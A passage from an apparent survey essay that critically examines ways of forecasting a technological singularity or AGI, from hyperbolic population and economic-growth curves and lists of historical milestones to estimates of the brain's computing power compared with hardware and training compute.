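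Different constants can also fit the past about as well. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the formula, notes that a singularity around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit if the exponent is 1.17. Scaled to pass through 2.5 billion in 1950, that curve gives 1.1 billion for 1800, while the 1960 formula gives 0.8 billion and the usual estimate is about 1 billion. For 2020 the two curves give 5 billion and 27 billion. Curves that differ only slightly in the past can therefore differ greatly near the singularity, and the singularities of these two are more than 70 years apart.

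In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that population at first grew exponentially, with hyperbolic growth beginning only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in 2030, close to the original date of 2026. Ediev also finds that the fit is excellent only from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. On this reading, von Foerster and colleagues applied their curve to 2,000 years of history, but it describes only about 300 of those years well.

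### From population to economic output

Ediev thinks the 1960 paper may still have captured a real process, in which larger populations generate more knowledge, which improves survival and allows further growth. The economist Michael Kremer built a formal theory on this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, everyone has some chance of inventing something, and inventions spread, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He assumes that income stayed near subsistence for most of history, so better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. The population growth rate was therefore proportional to population, as in the 1960 paper.

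Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back a million years and against a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut the inhabited world into separate regions. If more people mean more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. The ranking matched this prediction. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The test has only five cases, and the regions differed in many ways besides size.

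Kremer's theory also allows for the slowdown in population growth after 1960. In his model, people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer, which weakens the feedback from technology to population. Later forecasters prefer economic output as their indicator partly because it can keep growing when population doesn't. Output also rises faster than population. Bellina and colleagues fit it with the square of the hyperbola they use for population, so output quadruples while population doubles.

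Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted the same history with three periods of steady exponential growth, which gives a curve with no singularity. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years among farmers. The fitted doubling time approaches 6.3 years as industry takes over fully, though the actual world economy has taken more like 15 to 20 years to double. Growth in each new period was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than in the one before. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between one and two weeks. Hanson, an economist, suggested that this might happen within a century, but warned explicitly that the evidence was weak. He had only two past jumps to extrapolate from, and the historical record doesn't show what would cause another.

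In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model. In his version, the change in output over a short period has three parts: a gain proportional to output raised to a power above 1, a smaller term proportional to output itself, and a random shock that gets larger as output does. An exponent of exactly 1 would give exponential growth, and anything higher leads to a singularity. Roodman estimated an exponent of about 1.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by some 46 per cent. In half of his simulated futures, output became infinite by 2047.

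Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each observation and comparing its prediction with that observation. The Industrial Revolution was faster than predicted, and growth in recent decades was slower. In a rough calculation that leaves out the shocks and the smaller term, the number of years left before the singularity is 1/(0.55 × growth rate). A singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019, but the world economy was growing at about 3 per cent. Starting from 3 per cent, the formula gives a date around 2080, which still assumes that growth will start accelerating again. Roodman didn't take infinite output literally. He concluded that the long-run course of the economy is unstable, and when he added natural resources that production uses up, the model could produce a collapse as well as an explosion.

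### The ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that the older figures are too poor to support any of these curves. Many estimates of ancient population are little better than guesses. Published figures compiled by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1. Estimates of ancient output are worse, because researchers multiply an uncertain population by a guess at income per head. Garfinkel thinks a few separate accelerations, above all the Industrial Revolution, fit the record at least as well as a single law for the whole period.

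The 1960 formula illustrates his point. It gives a population of 95 million for AD 1 and 187 million for AD 1000, a doubling. Both figures are below the Census Bureau's ranges for those dates (254 to 345 million for AD 1000), and the ranges are wide enough that the population might not have grown at all in between.

Population growth has accelerated whichever ends of the ranges one picks for the ancient estimates. It averaged between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, about a tenth of the rate between 1800 and 1927. That rules out one constant growth rate for all of history, but it doesn't show whether growth followed a hyperbola or Hanson's steps. Yakovenko's fit also partly answers the concern about poor early data, because his hyperbola begins only around 1700 and the date at which it reaches infinity depends little on ancient estimates. But most of the growth since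 1700 comes from industrialisation and the fall in child mortality, which Garfinkel would count as one acceleration.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replied differently in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), putting more weight on the theory of growth than on the historical fit. If ideas raise output, and output funds more of whatever produces ideas, then growth can accelerate whether or not it did so in ancient times.

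### Replacing the missing researchers

In Kremer's model the loop has three links: people have ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people. The last link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In an essay, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers. A company with an AI system that can do research needs only chips and electricity to run a second one. The number of researchers would then grow with output, as it did when more output meant food for more people, and each new researcher would no longer take twenty years to raise.

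For growth to accelerate again, every doubling of output has to raise the growth rate, and two things could prevent that. First, ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of AI systems doing research would have to grow fast enough to offset that trend. Second, some steps may still depend on people or on physical experiments that can't be hurried, which would limit growth however many AI systems worked on the rest. Birchenall warns more generally in his *Science* article that current progress in AI may be real and important without leading to endlessly accelerating growth.

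Even if the loop restarts, we can't use the growth record to predict when. Restarting it would take AI that does research about as well as people do, which is close to the definition of AGI. Roodman's median of 2047 comes from a history in which people had all the ideas, and that history didn't depend on how hard such AI is to build.

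## Counting the milestones of evolution and history

Some forecasters extrapolate from a list of events instead of a measured quantity such as population or output. They list the greatest events in order, starting with the first stars or the origin of life and ending with a recent one such as the internet, and measure the gaps between them. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and the forecasters continue this pattern to predict the dates of future milestones.

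Extrapolating the shrinking gaps between milestones can also give a final date. If each gap is half as long as the one before, all future gaps add up to the length of the latest one. Infinitely many milestones would have to happen within that time, which is a finite-time singularity like the one in the 1960 population equation.

### Two lists

Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, published his list in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) and reprinted it in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). He collected dates from thirteen sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Where several events fell close together, he combined them into one milestone and averaged their dates, which can put an event millions of years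 from its actual date. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, but Modis dates it to 55 million years ago because it shares a milestone with the first primates.

His 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the internet. The table shows some of them.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion |
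| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 316 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 |
| Nuclear energy, transistor, structure of DNA | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, sequencing of the human genome | 5 | not yet known |

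The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used these milestones, except the Big Bang, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present, with both axes rising by factors of ten, and the points fell close to a straight line. He used the chart, along with trends in computing and other technologies, to argue for a coming "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change. He expected it around 2045, a date he did not calculate from the milestones.

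Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" and presented it in 2003. It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov and Modis didn't know of each other's work and shared no sources. Their choices differ a great deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match.

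### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev calculated the date that Kurzweil had not. Korotayev is a Moscow researcher in "big history", which treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one subject. He later published a fuller version of the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*.

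Korotayev followed Panov in converting each gap into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. A gap of 50 years is a rate of 0.02 milestones a year. He then looked for the hyperbola that best fitted the rates, with $t$ as the calendar year:

$$\text{Modis's list: } \frac{2.054}{2029 - t} \qquad\qquad \text{Panov's list: } \frac{1.886}{2027 - t}$$

The $R^2$ of a fit is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. It was 99.89 per cent for Modis's list and 99.91 per cent for Panov's.

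The numerator determines how quickly the gaps between milestones shrink. At 2.054, the wait for the next milestone is a little under half the time left until 2029. The wait is about a thousand years when 2029 is two thousand years away, and about a century when it is two hundred years away.

The agreement between the lists astonished Korotayev. He had many complaints about the events Modis and Panov had chosen and the dates they had given them, and he began to take the lists seriously only when he found that nearly the same formula fitted both. The singularity also fell within about two years of the one in the 1960 population equation. He concluded that evolution on Earth had followed a simple law for four billion years.

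### Take-off or slowdown

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue and to carry technology far beyond human abilities. Korotayev thinks the same curve points to a slowdown. His main evidence is world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same end date until the early 1970s and then began to level off. He expects the pace of milestones to level off too and believes the slowdown has already begun.

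Korotayev connects the two curves through the theory that more people produce more inventions. In Panov's list, the rate of milestones in human history has a correlation of 0.997 with world population. If people cause the milestones, the gaps between milestones should eventually stop shrinking as population growth slows. Korotayev also cites David LePoire, who expects change to slow because of costlier energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. Panov had used a different method on his own list and found a singularity in 2004. He then began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

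Korotayev is right that the hyperbola has to fail, since the rate of milestones can't become infinite. The comparison with population is weaker evidence about when it will fail. Population growth slowed because families had fewer children, which would not hold back invention if AI systems could do the work of researchers. The correlation doesn't establish when the hyperbola will fail either, because any two series that rise steeply towards the present will be highly correlated.

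There is also no good way to check the formula against recent events. Starting from the internet in 1995, it gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Candidates for all four dates are easy to find, but a stricter standard for what counts as a milestone could exclude them all.

### The same gaps on a bell-shaped curve

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he gets it from the milestones themselves. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If $I$ is the importance and $\Delta T_i$ the gap after milestone $i$, the added complexity is

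$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

Modis assumes that all his milestones are equally important, which makes $I$ a constant. Added complexity is then one divided by the gap, the quantity Korotayev calls a rate, so nobody has to measure complexity.

Modis plots this quantity against the milestone's number, from 1 to 28, instead of its calendar year. An exponential curve on his chart means each gap is shorter than the last by a constant factor. On a calendar axis the same pattern is a hyperbola, so his "exponential" and Korotayev's hyperbola describe the same acceleration.

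In the *Links* paper, first published in a journal in 2022, Modis fits two curves to the same data. One is the exponential. The other assumes that total complexity follows a logistic curve, so the complexity added by each milestone rises to a peak and then falls. Modis uses each curve to predict the dates of the next five milestones.

| Milestone | Date on the logistic curve | Date on the exponential curve |
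|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis finds that the exponential and logistic curves fit the past comparably well, except at the most recent data point, where the exponential is too high. Their predictions differ sharply. Infinitely many milestones occur by about 2021 on the exponential curve, while the wait between milestones grows to more than two centuries on the logistic curve.

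The nuclear energy milestone and the internet are 45 years apart. The gaps before that were 316, 123 and 50 years, so a gap of about 25 years would have continued the acceleration. Modis's case for a peak therefore depends heavily on where he placed his last two or three milestones, one of which combines the Second World War, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik under a single date.

Modis also makes a theoretical argument based on entropy, a measure of disorder. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is fully mixed coffee, but the swirls in between are complicated. If the world works the same way, its complexity must rise and then fall. But a cup of coffee with no outside supply of energy can only become more disordered, whereas the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. Even if the argument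 held, it wouldn't show that complexity is peaking now. Modis points out that the Sun is roughly halfway through its life, but the midpoint of a ten-billion-year lifetime is too imprecise to distinguish a peak in 2000 from one a million years later.

### Counting AI as the milestone

By 2022 Modis had seen no new milestone for 25 years, which he took as evidence against the exponential curve. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He also quoted two undated future milestones that Boyer had proposed, in which humans first devastate other species and the environment and then disappear.

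Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, decided that the next milestone had already happened with the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considered comparable to the internet or the printing press. He rebuilt his data, dropping everything before the domestication of fire and grouping 128 suggested events into 14 milestones. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the suggestions, which he checked and edited. The new fit puts the next milestone in 2052, or in 2050 if he uses only events that appear at least twice in his data. The one after that comes between 2085 and 2092.

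Modis deserves some credit for naming AI as a candidate in advance. But his suggestion covered so many fields that some advance before 2033 was almost certain to qualify, and he decided afterwards which event counted and what year to assign it. A proper test would have needed a rule, written down beforehand, for recognising a milestone, and someone other than Modis to apply it.

Even if AI in 2023 is the right choice of milestone, this one event barely favours the logistic curve, because the competing forecasts had similar errors. The logistic curve was 10 years too late, Korotayev's hyperbola was 11 years too early, and Modis's exponential was 14 years too early. Adding AI to the list also makes history look more like an acceleration, because the new gap between milestones is 28 years and the previous one was 45.

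Modis still finds that complexity is at its maximum, because the peak has moved. The old fit placed it at the internet, then the last milestone on the list, while the new fit places it about three quarters of the way from the internet to AI. Both times, the maximum fell close to the end of the data. The forecast for 2050 to 2052 will be just as hard to score unless Modis says in advance what would count as fulfilling it.

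### Why events crowd towards the present

A list of great events would probably cluster near the present even if history had moved at a constant pace, because people remember recent events better and have more records of them. Modis raised this problem himself in a 2012 book chapter, over the editor's objections. He wrote that people's greater awareness of recent events "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones." His example was a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either, though his 2025 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI.

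He now replies that people should still remember a handful of the most important events after 700,000 years. He adds that the forecast depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. This answers the worry about forgotten events fairly well. But it means the forecast depends on about six data points, and he doesn't address the opposite mistake of overrating recent events.

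The high $R^2$ doesn't remove the problem. Korotayev's data cover about nine orders of magnitude, and on logarithmic axes almost any list that thins out towards the past will lie near a straight line. If someone scattered 27 events at random between ten billion years ago and five years ago, giving each order of magnitude the same chance of receiving an event, the fit would typically have an $R^2$ of about 97 per cent. Modis's list fits even better because he spaced his milestones more evenly than chance would. In part of the 2025 study, he produced this spacing by sorting events into time bins that get longer by a constant factor going back and taking one average date from each bin.

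An $R^2$ of 99.89 per cent also allows large errors. Korotayev's formula gives a wait of about 1.1 million years after the first stone tools, but the gap in Modis's list is 1.6 million. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 changes the expected rate by 1 per cent or less for events more than 10,000 years old. The date therefore depends on the last few gaps in the list, and a nearly perfect fit over billions of years is little evidence for it.

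The predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on where the list of milestones stops. A simple estimate assumes that each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and the singularity, so the gap between the last two milestones equals the time from the latest one to the singularity. Stopping Modis's list at the steam engine gives 2093, at modern physics 2023, at nuclear energy 2000, and at the internet 2040. Adding AI gives 2051. A forecaster in 1900 would probably not have used a shortened version of today's list, because different events would have seemed greatest then.

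Another problem is the assumption that all milestones are equally important. In Modis's list, the appearance of the first orangutans counts for as much as the invention of writing. Even large errors in importance hardly matter in the distant past, where the gaps between milestones differ by factors of thousands or millions. But they matter a great deal near the supposed peak, because the last three known gaps, counting AI, are 50, 45 and 28 years, which differ by less than a factor of two. If modern physics was twice as important as the internet, it added more complexity, and the peak could have come around 1900.

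Population and economic output did grow much faster after 1700 than before, and the records of that acceleration don't depend on anyone's choice of great events. But lists of milestones can't show whether the acceleration followed one law for four billion years, or when it will end.

### New things from old ones

Bellina and colleagues suggest why milestones might come faster and faster. They start from the American biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the *adjacent possible*, which is everything that could arise in one step by combining things that already exist. Each new thing can be used in further combinations, so the number of possibilities grows much faster than the number of things. If single things count as combinations, three things can form seven combinations, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million.

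Combinations of many things are harder to achieve, so the model gives a combination of $i$ things the weight $\alpha^i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The weights of all combinations of $M$ things add up to $(1+\alpha)^M - 1$. For large $M$ the 1 is negligible, and the number of things grows at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \nu\,(1+\alpha)^{M}$$

where $\nu$ sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by $1+\alpha$. Solving the equation gives a hyperbola for the rate:

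$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{1/\ln(1+\alpha)}{t^* - t}$$

The singularity is at $t^*$. Bellina and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.67 for Modis's list, which makes the numerator 1.95, close to Korotayev's 2.054. For Panov's list, $\alpha$ is 0.84.

The model therefore explains the shape of the curve with one simple mechanism, but it is doubtful whether milestones work that way. Inventors can combine wheels with engines, but milestones such as the Cambrian explosion and the number zero don't combine like this. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, which is why they allow every combination. Patents suit the theory better, because each patent combines technologies that the US patent office has classified by code. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes, as the model predicts. But the number of codes increased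 only linearly for much of the record, so recombination produced exponential growth in patents over time, without a singularity.

Bellina and colleagues also refitted both lists. Panov's gave a singularity in 2016, give or take three years, and Modis's gave 2058, give or take 18. Part of the difference between 2058 and Korotayev's 2029 comes from a dating error. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. Correcting this brings their date for Modis's list down to about 2038. Different methods have given dates of 2004, 2016 and 2027 for Panov's list, so the agreement to within two years that impressed Korotayev was partly a result of his fitting method.

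As in the population model, the singularity disappears if time moves in fixed steps such as years. To forecast individual milestones, however, Bellina and colleagues move forward one milestone at a time. This gives milestones in 2045 and 2065, or in 2025 and 2045 after the same correction. The later date falls after the continuous model's singularity, and they present it as proof that the forecast can pass the singularity. But each gap between milestones is about two thirds of the one before, so the gaps have a finite sum. Continued unchanged, the procedure would fit infinitely many milestones into about 88 years after the internet, which means it postpones the singularity without removing it.

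Bellina and colleagues reject both Kurzweil's reading of the curve and Korotayev's. Their equations contain no limits on resources or anything else that could slow growth, so the date of the singularity can't be used to predict when a slowdown will come. A take-off forecast, meanwhile, assumes without direct evidence that the current pace of acceleration will last.

### Successive waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply logistic curves to AI's own history. They use the cumulative number of well-known AI systems built by each year from 1950 to 2023. Someone must still decide which systems are notable, but this count provides far more data than 14 or 28 milestones.

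AI has gone through periods of excitement followed by disappointment, so Jin and colleagues add several S-curves together:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

For each wave $i$, $a_i$ is the number of systems the wave eventually adds, $m_i$ is the year it grows fastest, and $w_i$ sets how long it lasts. The starting level is $a_0$. The best fit has three waves.

| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the end |
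|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

The third wave reaches about 97 per cent of its ceiling by 2040. Jin and colleagues conclude that current AI methods will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They found a similar peak, in late 2024, when they fitted a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers posted online since 2008.

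The three-wave model fits much better than an exponential, with an $R^2$ of 99.96 per cent against 94.5. The log-periodic power law, which some physicists use to study financial bubbles, fits almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 99.95 per cent. It combines oscillations with growth that speeds up towards a critical date. It also scores almost the same as the three-wave model on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises models for extra parameters. The three waves fit clearly better for systems from universities alone, but for the overall count it is hard to tell from the data whether a wave is about to subside or growth is accelerating towards a critical date.

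The ceiling of the third wave is also very uncertain, because the data end in 2023, about a year before the estimated midpoint, and a logistic curve's ceiling is extremely hard to estimate from data that stop before the midpoint. Jin and colleagues calculate their margin of error with a formula for straight-line fits, which doesn't capture this uncertainty. Even if the number of notable systems levelled off, AI might still be improving, since developers might build fewer but more capable systems.

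The condition about breakthroughs matters most for a forecast of AGI. In this model, a breakthrough would start a fourth wave. The second wave was about four times as large as the first, and the third about 26 times as large as the second, so the earlier waves are a poor guide to the size of a fourth. The intervals between waves were 36 and 31 years, but two intervals are too few to predict when another wave would begin.

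## Comparing computer power with the brain

Computer speed is a more objective indicator than a list of milestones. The oldest computational method of forecasting AGI starts with an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain. The forecaster then extrapolates the fall in computing prices to estimate when a machine that fast will become affordable. Finally, the forecaster claims that human-level AI will follow soon after the hardware.

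In 1970, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine had been built by 2003.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, repeatedly revised his prediction of when computers would match the brain's power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at about $10^{12}$ operations a second, a million times that of AI researchers' computers. Intel had just put a computer on a chip, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips within about ten years. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* repeated the ten-year estimate. By the end of the 1970s, he no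 longer expected a project on that scale and thought matching the brain would take about 20 years.

The early forecasts estimated what a rich and determined government could build, and when, but that funding never came. According to Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs kept running at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Budgets shrank and more research groups shared them, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

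In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec instead asked when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough, and answered 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he lowered the price to $1,000, arguing that human-like machines make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and predicted the 2020s.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

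$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

Moravec takes the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

or 100 million MIPS.

The second step is weaker than the first. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got $10^{13}$, but he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of $10^{12}$. He also underestimates the size of the retina, describing it as less than a centimetre square. A human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick, which makes the brain about 5,500 times as large and lowers the total to about $5 \times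 10^{12}$.

Moravec checked his result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, but nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain were a thousand times more powerful than Moravec thought, an efficiency of 1/30,000 would fit the match equally well, so the check hardly constrains his estimate.

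### Counting synapses instead

The more common approach is to count signals. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Researchers estimate the whole brain's operations per second by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and the number of operations needed to reproduce one spike's effect.

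In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used this method for his upper figure and Moravec's retina-based method for his lower one, giving a range of $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$. Ray Kurzweil counted synapses in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The table shows their inputs beside those of the physicist Max Tegmark. All four estimates are based on a brain with $10^{11}$ neurons.

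| Estimate | Synapses per neuron | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, upper figure | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | about $10^{17}$ |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Kurzweil 2005, upper figure | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | about $10^{19}$ |
| Tegmark 2017 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $10^{15}$ |

The largest disagreements are over how often neurons fire and how much computation each spike represents. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers many of the published firing rates too high. Kurzweil assumes 1,000 operations per spike to allow for complicated interactions in a neuron's branches. Another estimate, which treats the brain's proteins as processors, reaches $10^{21}$.

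The estimates vary partly because some are for a computer that only has to do what the brain does, which can leave out most of the biology, and others are for a simulation that has to reproduce it. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take between $10^{15}$ operations a second, for a simplified network, and $10^{43}$, for a model that includes the random behaviour of single molecules.

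Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and found a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s plausible. The low end corresponds to $10^{14}$ synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds, with one operation per spike. The high end corresponds to $10^{15}$ synapses that each receive one spike a second, with 100 operations per spike. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed.

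One argument for an upper limit on the brain's computing power comes from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most roughly $10^{22}$ bits a second.

Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing bridge. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, studying the brain can establish that some amount of computing is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

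Much of the dispute between experts is about the burden of proof. Some want evidence that a simulation needs more detail than the simple neuron models that have already worked, while others want evidence that a biological detail is unnecessary before leaving it out. The second group can point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

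### When the hardware arrived

Bostrom applied his range to the fastest supercomputers instead of cheap machines. The record in December 1997 was $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second, and he assumed speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the hardware equivalent of a human brain by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Reached |
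|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10^{13}$ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | by about 2012 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $10^{14}$ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | about 2020 |
| Bostrom, lower | $10^{14}$ | top supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper | $10^{17}$ | top supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | by 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | about $10^{16}$ | $1,000 computer | about 2020 | not yet |

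The supercomputer dates are the easiest to verify. In a postscript, Bostrom notes that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second by October 2005, so supercomputer speed had doubled about every 13 months since 1997. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, could do $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second.

The date when cheap machines match the brain depends on what counts as an operation. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling the RTX 3080 graphics card for $699. It did about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, and about a quarter as many in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,600 in 2020, enough to buy the card and a basic computer to put it in. But the card reaches its top speed only when multiplying tables of numbers, whereas Moravec's MIPS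 figures were for machines that could run any program. A stricter count would delay the date by a few years, but it would still fall in or near the 2020s.

Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for every operation per second, and he thought the brain had the same ratio. By that rule, his machine needed 100 million megabytes of memory. But the 2020 card had only 10,000 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of that.

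Moravec was right about the speed partly for the wrong reasons. He expected components that exploit quantum interference to replace ordinary transistors, and they haven't. Most of the later gains came from putting many simple processors on one chip, an approach his paper mentions only briefly. He was right to discount predictions that progress was about to stop. In the mid-1970s and again in 1996, engineers had published detailed reasons why it would soon end, and each time the industry found ways round the problems.

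### Fast enough, but untrained

Bostrom wrote in his 2005 postscript that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Human-level AI did not appear in 2020 either, when $10^{14}$ operations a second became affordable. GPT-3, the best-known language model that year, scored less than half as well as human experts on the MMLU test. It uses about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations to produce each word or part of a word. A machine with Moravec's speed and enough memory could therefore have produced over 200 of these a second, far faster than anyone talks, so a lack of speed was not what kept GPT-3 below human level.

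Moravec had evidence that ability follows computer power. Programs with 1 MIPS could track a white line, 10 MIPS could follow complicated patches of grey, and 100 MIPS could keep a vehicle on a road. AI had stagnated for thirty years while the computers used for it got no faster, then revived in the 1990s when they sped up. He concluded that hardware determines how fast AI advances, and the later success of neural networks on graphics chips supports a version of that view. But his calculation covered only the computing needed to run a finished system, and training a neural network takes vastly more.

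Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A machine running constantly at $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about a hundred years to do that many.

A later model shows how much training can improve performance without faster hardware to run the model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, has about a twentieth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-3, so it needs about a twentieth of the computing to run. In compressed form it fits on the 2020 graphics card. It scored about 67 per cent on MMLU, against GPT-3's 43, after more than twice as much training compute. Better methods and data also contributed to the higher score.

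Moravec had anticipated part of this. His 1998 paper predicts that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning, and manufacturers would then copy the results into every robot. A machine a thousand times faster than his $10^{14}$ figure could have trained GPT-3 in 36 days. But he never estimated how much training human-level ability would take, so his predicted date didn't account for it.

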